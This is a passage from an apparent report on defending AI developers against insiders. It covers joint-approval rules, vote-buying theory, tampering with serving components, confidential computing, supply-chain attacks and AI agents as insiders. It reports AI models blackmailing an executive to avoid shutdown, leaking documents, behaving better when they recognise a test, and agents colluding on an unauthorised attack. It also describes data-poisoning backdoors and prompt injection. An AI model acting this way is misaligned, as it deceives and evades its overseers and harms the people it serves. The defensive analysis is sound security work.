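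This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that colleagues act independently. They eat lunch together, owe each other favours and know when someone is too busy to read a request properly. Suppose a lone compromised member of the ten has a 20% chance of winning over a colleague. The chance that exactly one member is compromised is about 9.1%, and a fifth of that is 1.8%. Adding the original 0.43% gives about 2.3%, more than five times as high, but still much lower than the 9.6% without the rule.

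Extra signatures help less when people can persuade each other. If everyone were independent, a 3-of-10 rule would reduce the risk to about 1 in 8,800. But if two compromised members also have a 20% chance of winning over a third, the risk is about 0.46%. The third signature then cuts the risk by a factor of five instead of nearly 40. A company with a two-person rule could instead make persuasion harder. Halving the chance of persuasion to 10% would cut its risk from 2.3% to about 1.3%.

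Some failures affect all the approvers at once. Approvers may all sign requests with the same flawed software, or depend on the same manager for their pay. If such a failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, requiring more signatures cannot bring the total annual risk below 1%.

### Paying for decisive votes

The 20% figure is based on the assumption that persuasion is a matter of luck, but an outsider can also design offers that exploit how a group makes decisions. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a majority vote can be bought for almost nothing.

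A hypothetical five-member committee at an AI developer has to decide whether to give a partner company access to the developer's research systems. All five members oppose the idea, since each would lose the equivalent of $100,000 if it passed, perhaps because their shares would fall. An outsider offers each member $10 for voting yes, plus $100,000 if that vote proves decisive. A yes vote is decisive when exactly two of the other four members also vote yes.

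| Other members voting yes | Member's result from voting no | Member's result from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $0 | $10 |
| 2 | $0 | $10, after losing $100,000 and receiving $100,010 |
| 3 or 4 | −$100,000 | −$99,990 |

Voting yes leaves a member $10 better off in every row, so all five vote yes. No single vote then decides the outcome, so the outsider pays only $50, while the members lose $500,000 between them. Promising each other beforehand to vote no doesn't help, because each member still gains $10 by breaking the promise.

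One person with the same interests and full authority would have demanded at least $100,000. A committee can therefore be cheaper to bribe than one person, because each member expects that the others may pass the proposal anyway. Dal Bó suggests this could help explain why some American interest groups obtain political favours worth far more than they spend. This is weak evidence for the theory, because those groups may be giving money to politicians who already agree with them.

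Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful in a company. The outsider has to see how each member voted, and the members have to believe that the outsider would pay a large sum to anyone whose vote decided the outcome. Dal Bó points out that a large corporation that deals with many legislatures could build a reputation for keeping such promises. A criminal who contacts a committee once has no such reputation, and the members couldn't sue over an unpaid bribe.

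The basic model also leaves out the guilt and the risk of prison that a member might face for voting the wrong way. Dal Bó adds these in a later version, which changes the result a great deal. If the guilt and risk of voting yes were equivalent to losing $1 million, the outsider's cheapest plan would be to pay three members $1.1 million each. If they were equivalent to losing only $20,000, the outsider could buy four votes, so that none was decisive, for about $80,000 in total. Buying a committee's approval cheaply is therefore a more realistic threat to decisions about partners, budgets or security deadlines than to the release of weights, where a corrupt approval would be a serious crime.

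Unlike Dal Bó's voters, committee members can also report an offer. If each of the five independently has a 30% chance of reporting, an outsider who approaches all of them has an 83% chance of being reported by at least one. The scheme costs little but is very likely to be discovered, unless the outsider can first make the members reluctant to talk to the security team.

### Rules that make a group harder to buy

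Dal Bó also works out how different voting rules change the price. The figures below apply his results to the same five members, assuming they lose nothing personally by voting yes.

| Rule | Approximate cost to the outsider |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, with votes the outsider can see | $50 |
| Majority vote, with secret votes | $300,000 |
| Unanimity | $500,000 |
| Majority vote, but all five together can switch to unanimity first | $100,000 |
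| Majority vote, but any one member can switch to unanimity first | $500,000 |

Secret votes work because the outsider can't tell which votes were decisive. It can only make payment conditional on the proposal passing, and it then has to compensate three members in full. The price is the same if votes are open but the outsider can make only simple offers of money for a yes vote.

Votes are hard to keep secret in a small group. If the result is five to nil, everyone knows how each member voted, so the committee should announce only whether the proposal passed. A bribed member might also photograph their ballot to prove how they voted.

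Secret votes also prevent the company from seeing who approved a bad decision. Dal Bó concludes that secrecy is most useful when members care mainly about the outcome. Open votes are safe when each member faces strong personal consequences for voting badly, and they let the company remove members who do. A developer could therefore record the name of everyone who approves access to weights, and let a committee vote secretly on which partners to admit.

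Under unanimity every member has a veto, so every yes vote is decisive and the outsider has to bribe all of them. Requiring four of the five votes is enough if at least one member would refuse any bribe, because each of the others is then decisive. But a veto also lets a hostile actor block a decision by winning over one person. Vetoes therefore suit decisions such as exporting weights, where doing nothing is usually safe, but not a decision to fix a security flaw.

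One compromise is to let members change the voting rule. They vote secretly on whether to require unanimity before they vote on the proposal itself. If any one member can impose unanimity, the outsider can profit only if the proposal is worth more to it than the five members together would lose. But Dal Bó acknowledges that a real committee might get very little done this way, since any member could block a proposal they disliked.

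A two-person rule gives each person a veto. A 2-of-10 rule can lose this advantage if the software sends every request to all ten custodians. If six of them sign, no single signature is decisive, and each signer can assume that someone else has read the request. The software should ask exactly as many people as the rule requires.

Changing the committee's membership is another defence, although Dal Bó's model doesn't include it. If a company draws five members by lot from a pool of 15 an hour before they meet, an outsider doesn't know whom to bribe before the draw. The outsider can approach most of the pool, which gives more people a chance to report it, or try to corrupt three of the five members within the hour. For access to weights, though, the pool should stay small.

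### Winning people over one after another

Employees considering leaving for a rival, or joining a colleague in breaking a rule, can wait to see what others do, whereas committee members vote once. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, analysed separate contracts between one party and several people whose choices affect each other.

*Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture by Halac (2024), gives an example with two people. Each loses 2 by acting alone, or 1 if both act. Paying each of them 1 is enough if they trust each other to act, but they might both refuse. To be sure of both, the payer gives one person 2, which makes acting worthwhile whatever the other does. The other person can then expect the first to act and needs only 1. The total is 3, compared with 4 if the payer gave each person enough to act alone.

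The savings grow with the size of the group. Suppose that five researchers would each want $100,000 to move to a rival, minus $25,000 for each colleague who also moves. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) derives a formula by which the rival can pay them $100,000, $75,000, $50,000, $25,000 and nothing, for a total of $250,000 instead of $500,000. The five may be equally good at their jobs, but the last one accepts nothing because the other four are leaving.

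People also differ in how many colleagues would follow them. Bernstein and Winter show that the payer should favour those whom others most want to join. They cite data on American shopping malls, where large stores that attract customers for the other shops occupy over 58% of the space but pay only 10% of the rent. A respected senior researcher may have a similar effect on a laboratory. If that person leaves, or is known to be unhappy, recruiting the rest of the team becomes cheaper.

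The theory fits open poaching better than espionage, because a rival company can announce that it has hired a famous researcher, while an intelligence service generally has to keep its recruits secret. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that offers of this kind can succeed when everyone can see them, but not when they are private and people who receive a surprising offer don't change their beliefs about what others were offered.

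An attacker can claim to have already recruited the other people whose agreement it needs, even if it hasn't. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who was convicted of jury tampering in 1964. A witness's testimony suggests that Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. An employee who hears that colleagues have agreed to something improper should report it, because the claim may be false and the employee has no safe way to check it alone.

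A company can use the same logic to encourage reporting. Accusing a senior manager is risky for someone acting alone, but much less so if others are making the same complaint. If the company fully protects the first person who speaks up, others will need less courage to follow.

### Setting colleagues against each other

A hostile actor can also weaken a group without recruiting any of its members, by destroying their trust in one another. A well-documented example is COINTELPRO, a secret programme the FBI ran against American political groups from 1956 to 1971. The Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, reported in 1976 that about 28% of the programme's efforts were meant to set members of a group against each other or turn allied groups into enemies. FBI agents sent anonymous letters attacking leaders, told informants to raise divisive subjects, and set up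 splinter groups to draw members away.

Attackers have also made loyal members look like informants. In 1964 the FBI forged and planted an informant's report that appeared to come from William Albertson, a Communist Party official in New York. The party expelled him, although he had never worked for the FBI.

The Church Committee's evidence shows what the FBI did more clearly than what it achieved, since many of these groups would have quarrelled anyway. The groups also had far fewer ways to check a forgery than a large company has. But the Albertson case shows how an attacker can use a group's fear of infiltration against it. A developer that suspends a custodian because of an anonymous tip may be removing its most careful approver on a hostile actor's behalf. It should treat the tip as a lead, check any document against the original records, and ask who would gain if the accused person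 left.

A hostile actor could use real messages instead of forgeries to divide a company's staff. Someone who breaks into a staff forum, as a hacker did at OpenAI in 2023, can read staff disagreements as well as technical details. Publishing only the part of a discussion in which one team mocks another could do lasting damage, because the words would be genuine. The company's best reply may be to show both teams the rest of the conversation.

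Existing grievances make it easier for an attacker to divide people. Researchers may resent how a company shares out credit, pay or computing power, and an outsider can encourage that resentment without inventing anything. Until May 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements under which former employees who criticised it could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after they became public. Rules like these create a real grievance and discourage people from raising it openly.

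Job offers can divide a team even if nobody accepts. If two members of a team of eight receive very large offers, the other six can feel that they are worth less. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Competition for talent is enough to explain such offers, but a hostile state could make similar ones through a front company, and the employees would see little difference. If a company treats everyone with an outside offer as disloyal, employees will stop reporting offers, including any from front companies.

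### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as board chairman, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered jobs to both men and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. Within five days Altman reached an agreement to return, and three of those four directors left the board.

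No public evidence shows that a hostile actor caused the crisis. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman. The crisis still shows how quickly a developer's leadership can split. Dismissing Altman required the votes of four of the six directors, and only four voted for it, so any one of them could have prevented it.

The staff letter resembles the cases that Segal and Halac describe. An employee who left alone would have given up valuable shares and familiar colleagues. Leaving with hundreds of others for a guaranteed job at Microsoft would have been a much smaller sacrifice, and everyone could see the offer and the growing list of names. Many employees also thought the board was wrong, so money and safety in numbers don't fully explain the letter.

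A hostile actor could exploit a leadership dispute without having caused it. Hundreds of people who expect to leave may start copying their work, and approvers may not know whose instructions are valid. A developer can decide in advance that all routine copying of weights will stop during such a dispute. It can also grant custodians their authority in a written rule that stays in force regardless of who is chief executive.

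The best-known cases do not show whether anyone has deliberately tried to split an AI developer's staff. The charges against Linwei Ding concern stolen files, those against the accomplices of North Korean workers concern false identities, and those against Abdulrahman Alfozan concern a hidden recorder. None alleges an attempt to turn colleagues against each other. This is only weak evidence that such attempts are rare, because a successful one might look like ordinary office politics.

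### Keeping approvers independent

Approvers are harder to influence together if they work in different teams, under different managers. A colleague on the requester's own team may hesitate to refuse because they don't want to annoy a friend or delay a shared deadline. But someone from another team may not understand the request. For the most sensitive actions, a company can require one approver who knows the work and another who has no stake in it. An AI model could add a further check, though it would have its own weaknesses.

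Choosing the approver at random makes it harder for a recruit to have an accomplice approve a request. If one of ten custodians makes a request and has one accomplice among the other nine, the software will pick the accomplice only one time in nine. The recruit could keep cancelling the request and trying again, which would give a better than even chance of reaching the accomplice within six attempts. To prevent this, the software should send a repeated request back to the same approver and show cancelled requests to the security team.

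Approvers also need to know what they are approving. They learn much less from a message that an engineer "needs access to storage" than from the name of the file, its size and where it will go. A company can check whether approvers read requests by occasionally sending some that they should refuse. If they approve 40% of these tests, inattention is a bigger problem than persuasion was in the earlier example. Using 40% instead of 20% raises the yearly risk for ten custodians from about 2.3% to 4.1%. An approver who fails should get more time or fewer requests, since punishment would mostly teach people to watch for tests.

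Staff need separate channels for security reports and for disagreements with management. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers disclose, mainly to regulators in confidence, whether employees have a confidential way to report that they think someone is targeting them. Those reports can go to the security team. An employee who thinks the company is releasing a model too early should be able to tell someone outside their management line, such as an independent director. If the security team handles both, it ends up with a list of critics, and employees have reason to keep quiet about both kinds of concern.

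People should also be able to report their own honest mistakes without being blamed. An approver who realises on Tuesday that Monday's request looked wrong can still prevent a theft, but only by admitting that they signed it. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI company could similarly protect careless approvers from punishment if they come forward, without protecting people who took money.

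The protection has to be the same for everyone. If a company is more suspicious of reports from Chinese employees, it will hear less from some of the people a foreign state is most likely to approach.

### Dissent as a safeguard

Employees may fairly worry that a company will use fear of division as an excuse to silence them. The people who prevent harm in an organisation are often those managers find difficult. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. A security team trained to look for divisive behaviour might have noticed these employees before the problem they reported.

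COINTELPRO supports this worry, because a security agency ran the programme against groups whose dissent it considered a threat. A developer that planted rumours about its internal critics, or secretly encouraged their colleagues to avoid them, would use the same methods. It would also teach its staff to distrust one another, which a hostile actor would otherwise have to do itself.

An approver who never refuses a request adds no protection to joint approval, just as a director who can't vote against the chief executive provides no oversight. Companies should therefore protect approvers who refuse, for example by checking whether they later get worse reviews or whether requesters start avoiding them.

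Responding is difficult when a hostile actor promotes a complaint that is true. Suppose fake accounts spread a leaked memo showing that a company skipped a safety test. The company has good reason to find out who took the memo and who runs the accounts, but it still has to run the test. The employees who raised the problem internally may have had nothing to do with the leak. The company should have different people investigate the leak and decide whether the complaint was justified.

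## Protecting the systems that run the models

Joint approval applies when someone asks to copy weights or change code, but nobody approves each request that a model answers. Model-serving components are the servers, software, instructions, filters and accounts that load the model, pass it requests and return its answers. Someone who controls one of these components may be able to read users' conversations or alter the model's answers without asking a custodian for the weights.

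### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request first reaches a gateway, which checks the user's account and decides which model should answer. Other software then assembles the text the model will read, including any documents it needs and the system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see. Filters look for forbidden requests. An inference server, which holds the model's weights in the memory of its AI chips, calculates the answer. More filters check the answer before the gateway returns it, and the company may store the conversation.

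| Component | What an insider or compromised supplier could do there | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and accounts | Read requests, steal keys, send requests to a different model | Short-lived keys with narrow permissions, alerts when routing changes |
| System prompt | Alter the answers every user receives | Approval by a second person, a log of every version |
| Filters | Let through what the company forbids, or block what it allows | Reviewed changes, regular test requests with a known correct result |
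| Inference server | Copy the weights, read conversations, load a different model | Signed software, a check on the weights as they load, protected hardware, limits on outgoing data |
| Stored conversations | Read users' private information | Encryption, early deletion, access only for a stated case |
| Build system, which produces the software for all of the above | Insert harmful code that arrives as a normal update | Signed builds, isolated build machines, approval of each release |

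The gateway is an attractive target because it holds so many keys. Researchers at the security company Check Point found a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies use to reach several AI providers. Anyone with an account, including an employee with read-only access, could take over the whole gateway. A second flaw let users capture the company's keys to its AI providers. LiteLLM has fixed both, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*.

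Signed builds and checks on weights work similarly. The build system attaches a cryptographic signature to finished software, and servers won't run anything without it. For the weights, the company calculates a fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one weight. The server recalculates the fingerprint when it loads the model and stops if the two don't match.

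Both checks show only that nobody has changed the file since someone approved it. If an insider alters the weights before the company records the fingerprint, the altered model will pass both checks. Nobody who can change the weights should therefore be able to record fingerprints. Logs should likewise go to storage that the serving system's administrators can't edit.

### Grok's system prompt

The best public example of someone tampering with a serving component comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed because the replies were out of place.

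xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and "core values", according to the statement quoted by IT-Online. xAI did not say who was responsible, as Neowin (2025) noted, and it did not publish the altered text. Grok gave users its own description of the instruction, but a chatbot's account of its prompt is unreliable.

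xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt got around it. The company promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

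This was the second such incident in three months. The Decoder (2025) reported that in February Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that xAI had also blamed that on an unauthorised prompt change. Either xAI did not tighten its review after February or the tighter review did not work.

The person who changed the prompt did not need to alter the model's weights, and the change affected users immediately. It was also crude, and a hostile actor might prefer something subtler, such as making a model recommend one supplier slightly more often. If a secret change made the model recommend that supplier in 55% of its answers to a certain question instead of the usual 50%, no user would notice. A company that asked the question about 1,600 times before the change and 1,600 times after it would detect the difference about four times in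 five, but it would first have to think of testing that question.

Publishing prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but they can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. Publishing them also doesn't prevent a company from approving a bad change. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages after an update that, according to xAI, reactivated outdated instructions for about 16 hours.

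### Confidential computing

Companies can use special hardware to prove what a server is running. They normally encrypt model weights and conversations on disk and when sending them over a network. But an ordinary processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and the machine's administrator can usually read its memory then.

Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The processor runs the model in an isolated area, encrypts what it writes to the server's main memory, and keeps the encryption key inside the chip, so an employee at the cloud company who read that memory would see only scrambled data.

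The technique also includes a check called attestation. The developer records the fingerprint of the software it has approved to handle the weights. When a server starts, its chip calculates the fingerprint of the software that has loaded and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. A separate key server sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is valid and the two fingerprints match. If an administrator had added a program to copy the weights, the fingerprints would differ and the server would not receive the key. A similar check can cover the system prompt, so that a customer's device won't send a request to a server whose prompt has changed.

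RAND's 2024 study recommended confidential computing to protect weights in use, but the technique has several weaknesses. Whoever controls the list of approved software can approve something harmful, so changes to it need the two-person rule. Approved software can also contain flaws. The size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal something about what a user is doing. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which has its own insider risks.

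Physical access is another weakness. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, which let them forge attestations. Chip makers generally say their products aren't designed to resist such attacks. A developer that uses confidential computing therefore still needs locked server rooms and supervised technicians, particularly in data centres it doesn't own.

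Attestation can't detect sabotage that happened before the developer approved the model.

### Sabotage during training

The best-known claim of insider sabotage at an AI developer concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the damage involved 8,000 AI chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. Chinese media later reported that it was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

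Nearly everything public about the case comes from ByteDance or from anonymous posts. Outsiders haven't seen the code, and no independent investigation has become public. The case makes it plausible that a junior employee with ordinary access to training machines can waste a lot of work, but it doesn't suggest that anyone recruited the employee involved.

If sabotage makes training fail, the team will eventually investigate why its model isn't improving. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until a trigger appears. In the 2025 study that produced the figure of 250 malicious documents, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how easily someone could plant a backdoor through training data.

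In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, though they made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

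Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents for the largest training set as for the smallest. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would have meant about 43 times as many documents for the largest set. A large training set therefore offers less protection than researchers had thought.

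The largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training, both of which would be far more useful to a hostile actor. Developers also train their models further after the initial training, which may weaken a backdoor. An outsider would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

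An insider who prepares training data could use it to plant a backdoor in the model. A developer can make this harder by recording where each batch of data came from and who added it, computing a cryptographic hash of the final dataset to detect later changes, and requiring a second person to approve late additions. These records would also help the developer trace a backdoor to its source.

Inspecting the finished model is much less reliable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods from the US research programme on hidden flaws. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is quick but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably more successful in the programme's tests, but it needs far more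 computing power. Today's large language models have so many possible triggers that the traditional methods are impractical. Even when testers find a backdoor, nobody knows how to remove it completely without damaging the model.

The programme also found that models pick up "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An investigator who finds a strange trigger therefore can't assume that someone planted it. Reese and colleagues focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from others. A developer that has kept its own data and training records can investigate more directly.

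### Compromised software suppliers

AI developers also depend on free software packages that other people maintain. Those maintainers can send code to a developer's machines through updates, so an attacker who takes over a package gains some of an insider's access. Attackers did this repeatedly in 2026.

In March, attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM said it suspected a link to credentials stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy, a tool that companies use to find security flaws. One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated (The Next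 Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). If the suspected link to Trivy is real, an attack on a security tool led to the breaches at LiteLLM and Mercor, and may have exposed the training methods of several leading developers.

On 31 March, hackers believed to be linked to North Korea compromised Axios, a software library with more than 100 million weekly downloads. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. That process had access to the certificate that identifies Mac apps as genuine OpenAI products, so anyone who stole the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look real. OpenAI replaced the certificate, although it found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or accessed user data, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026).

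About a month later OpenAI had to replace the certificate again. Malicious packages from a project called TanStack infected two employees' devices, and the attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories that those employees could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that, after the Axios incident, the company had begun introducing a setting that blocks packages until they have been public for a minimum time, but the two devices didn't have it yet.

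Delaying updates helps because other people usually find malicious versions quickly. The same campaign infected packages from the French developer Mistral AI for a little over three hours, so a company that waited a day before installing updates would have avoided them. The company would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and someone to decide which fixes are urgent.

The attackers offered to sell nearly 450 of Mistral's code repositories for $25,000. Mistral confirmed the breach but said the stolen code did not come from its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were unaffected, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). Mistral's assurances, like OpenAI's, come from the company's own investigation.

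The TanStack attack also showed that a signed build can be malicious. The attackers manipulated the project's own build system into publishing 84 malicious versions, each with a valid certificate of origin. Journal du Net's *Supply chain attack* (2026) calls this the first documented case in npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. The certificates correctly identified where the software came from, but that did not protect anyone who installed it.

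In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time. After March, the company had allowed releases only from an account tied to one laptop in its office. Early in the week of the attack, it temporarily relaxed this rule so that two engineers could send customers daily fixes, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Any two engineers could then trigger and approve a release between them. The attackers had stolen access tokens, which work like passwords, from several engineers. They used one account to trigger the release, another to approve it, and a third to delete some of the records.

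This two-person rule involved only one person. LiteLLM's own systems "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). An approval is much stronger if the approver has to touch a physical key, since a thief can't copy the key from a file. Any exception to the rule should require approval from people outside the team with the deadline, and should expire automatically.

The attack relied on the master key to an internal tool, which LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. LiteLLM removed the file but never cancelled the key, which still worked in October, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen cloud accounts could reach. By late October,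 no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

The attacks continued into November, when Microsoft's package for building AI agents distributed credential-stealing software, according to Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (2026). None of these reports involves an employee who turned against their company. But a system can't distinguish an engineer from a thief who holds the engineer's token, so most of the same defences apply to both.

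### AI agents as insiders

The key LiteLLM had leaked was for a platform that runs AI agents, which are models that act through tools and accounts over many steps. The agents needed an account that could only propose code changes, but the company had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of all its code, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The platform therefore had far more access than it needed, and the attacker took that access without any agent misbehaving.

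An outsider can also manipulate the agent itself through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the agent will read. An email or web page might tell the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send someone a file, and the agent may obey. This is the closest equivalent to recruiting an agent, but it takes seconds and doesn't require building a relationship. Filters catch some attempts, but developers are safer if they assume an agent will sometimes obey and limit what it could then do. For instance, an agent that reads messages from strangers shouldn't also be able to send confidential files outside the company.

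Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, consider how much of the experience of managing human insiders applies to AI. Martin formerly ran the British government agency that advises on protective security. They compare humans and AI models on features such as intention, outside influence, access, and whether the problem began before or after joining. The table draws partly on their comparisons, and its right-hand column assesses how well each practice carries over.

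| Practice for people | Equivalent for an AI agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Fingerprint of the model's weights | Very well, since a fingerprint is harder to fake than a passport |
| CV and references | Published description of the model, test results, record of past misbehaviour | Partly, since the developer writes much of it |
| Check for debts and foreign ties | Origin of the model and its training data | Poorly, since neither reveals a motive |
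| Interview or psychological test | Thousands of automated tests | Well for common problems, less well for rare or hidden ones |
| Limits on access | The same limits | Very well |
| Monitoring and colleagues' reports | Logs of every action, review by another model | Well, if the reviewer doesn't share the agent's weaknesses |
| Punishment | None for the agent, though a company can still deter outsiders | Hardly at all |

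The biggest advantage of vetting an AI model rather than a job candidate is that a company can test the model in far more situations. Rare behaviour is still hard to find. If an agent misuses its access in one task in 10,000, a thousand tests have only about a 10% chance of showing it, while 30,000 tests have about a 95% chance. At a company whose agents perform a million tasks a month, this misuse would happen about 100 times a month. These figures assume that the tests resemble the real work and that the model behaves the same way in both.

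Vetting also has to be more frequent. Most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining, and Martin and Mercer point out that a model can change too, for example after new training or after well-meaning developers have edited its instructions many times. A company should therefore repeat the tests after every significant update. It should also look for "privilege creep", in which permissions accumulate because nobody removes the old ones. An agent may be even more prone to this than people are, because its managers are tempted to grant any permission it requests to finish a task.

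The most important difference between models and human staff is that copies of a model share the same weights, while human custodians have different friends, debts and opinions. A message that fools one copy will probably fool another copy checking its work. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, which should help, though models trained on similar data may still share some weaknesses. For the most sensitive actions, one of the two approvers should be a person.

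Their argument that language models don't scheme because they lack human-like consciousness is less convincing, because a developer has to stop an agent from copying the weights whether or not the agent is conscious of doing so. But they are right that the search for warning signs is even less advanced in models than in people, where it is already weak.

Rules written for human insiders may not cover AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues found that most US government definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or "personnel". They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both. An organisation should also decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model and how to withdraw its access. Their advice is for government agencies, but it applies equally to developers, whose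 own agents may have access to code and training runs.

These controls may not be enough for much more capable models. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argues that no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more intelligent than humans. Strong containment could still provide time to find something better.

### Agents that act against instructions

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment on whether AI agents would act like hostile insiders. Researchers tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model controlled a company's email and had a goal such as promoting American industry. It read that an executive with different goals planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model.

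Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared. In another scenario, every model sometimes passed confidential documents to a rival company whose aims matched its own. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

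Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial, since the researchers put the affair and the shutdown in front of the model together and left it few other ways to pursue its goal. At the time, the company knew of no case of this behaviour in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming models more generally. It compared this research to early claims that apes had learned language, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and on describing animals in human terms. That criticism applies more to claims about a model's motives than to the percentages, but a high percentage in a contrived situation is still weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

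Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Good results may therefore partly reflect models recognising tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed almost none of this misconduct in such scenarios. But that model also stated more often that it thought it was being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

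In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought they were mainly trying to learn how a test of their hacking skills was scored. They were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working on the test in isolation, but according to METR the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. There is no sign that an outsider recruited them, and a hacking test encourages attacks in a way that office work doesn't. But the incident shows that many agents can join in something their developer never approved.

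A developer therefore has to control which agents can communicate with each other and which files each can open, and it needs a way to stop all the agents at once. A company that suspects a person can suspend one account and start asking questions, but suspending one agent in July would have left hundreds of others attacking.

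## Detecting and investigating a suspected insider

A company can suspend an employee's account in seconds, but it first needs a reason to suspect that employee among the thousands who use the same systems. Most warnings turn out to have an innocent explanation, so the security team has to find the few that matter without treating every flagged employee as guilty.

### Where warnings come from

Access logs record who opened which file, when, and from which device. They are hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the person's job. A chip designer may read 40 chip documents the evening before a meeting, but the same reading would be odd for someone who works on billing. Companies also delete old logs to save money or protect privacy. If Google had kept network records for only six months, it could not have traced Linwei Ding's main uploads, which ended almost eight months before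 the company searched for them.

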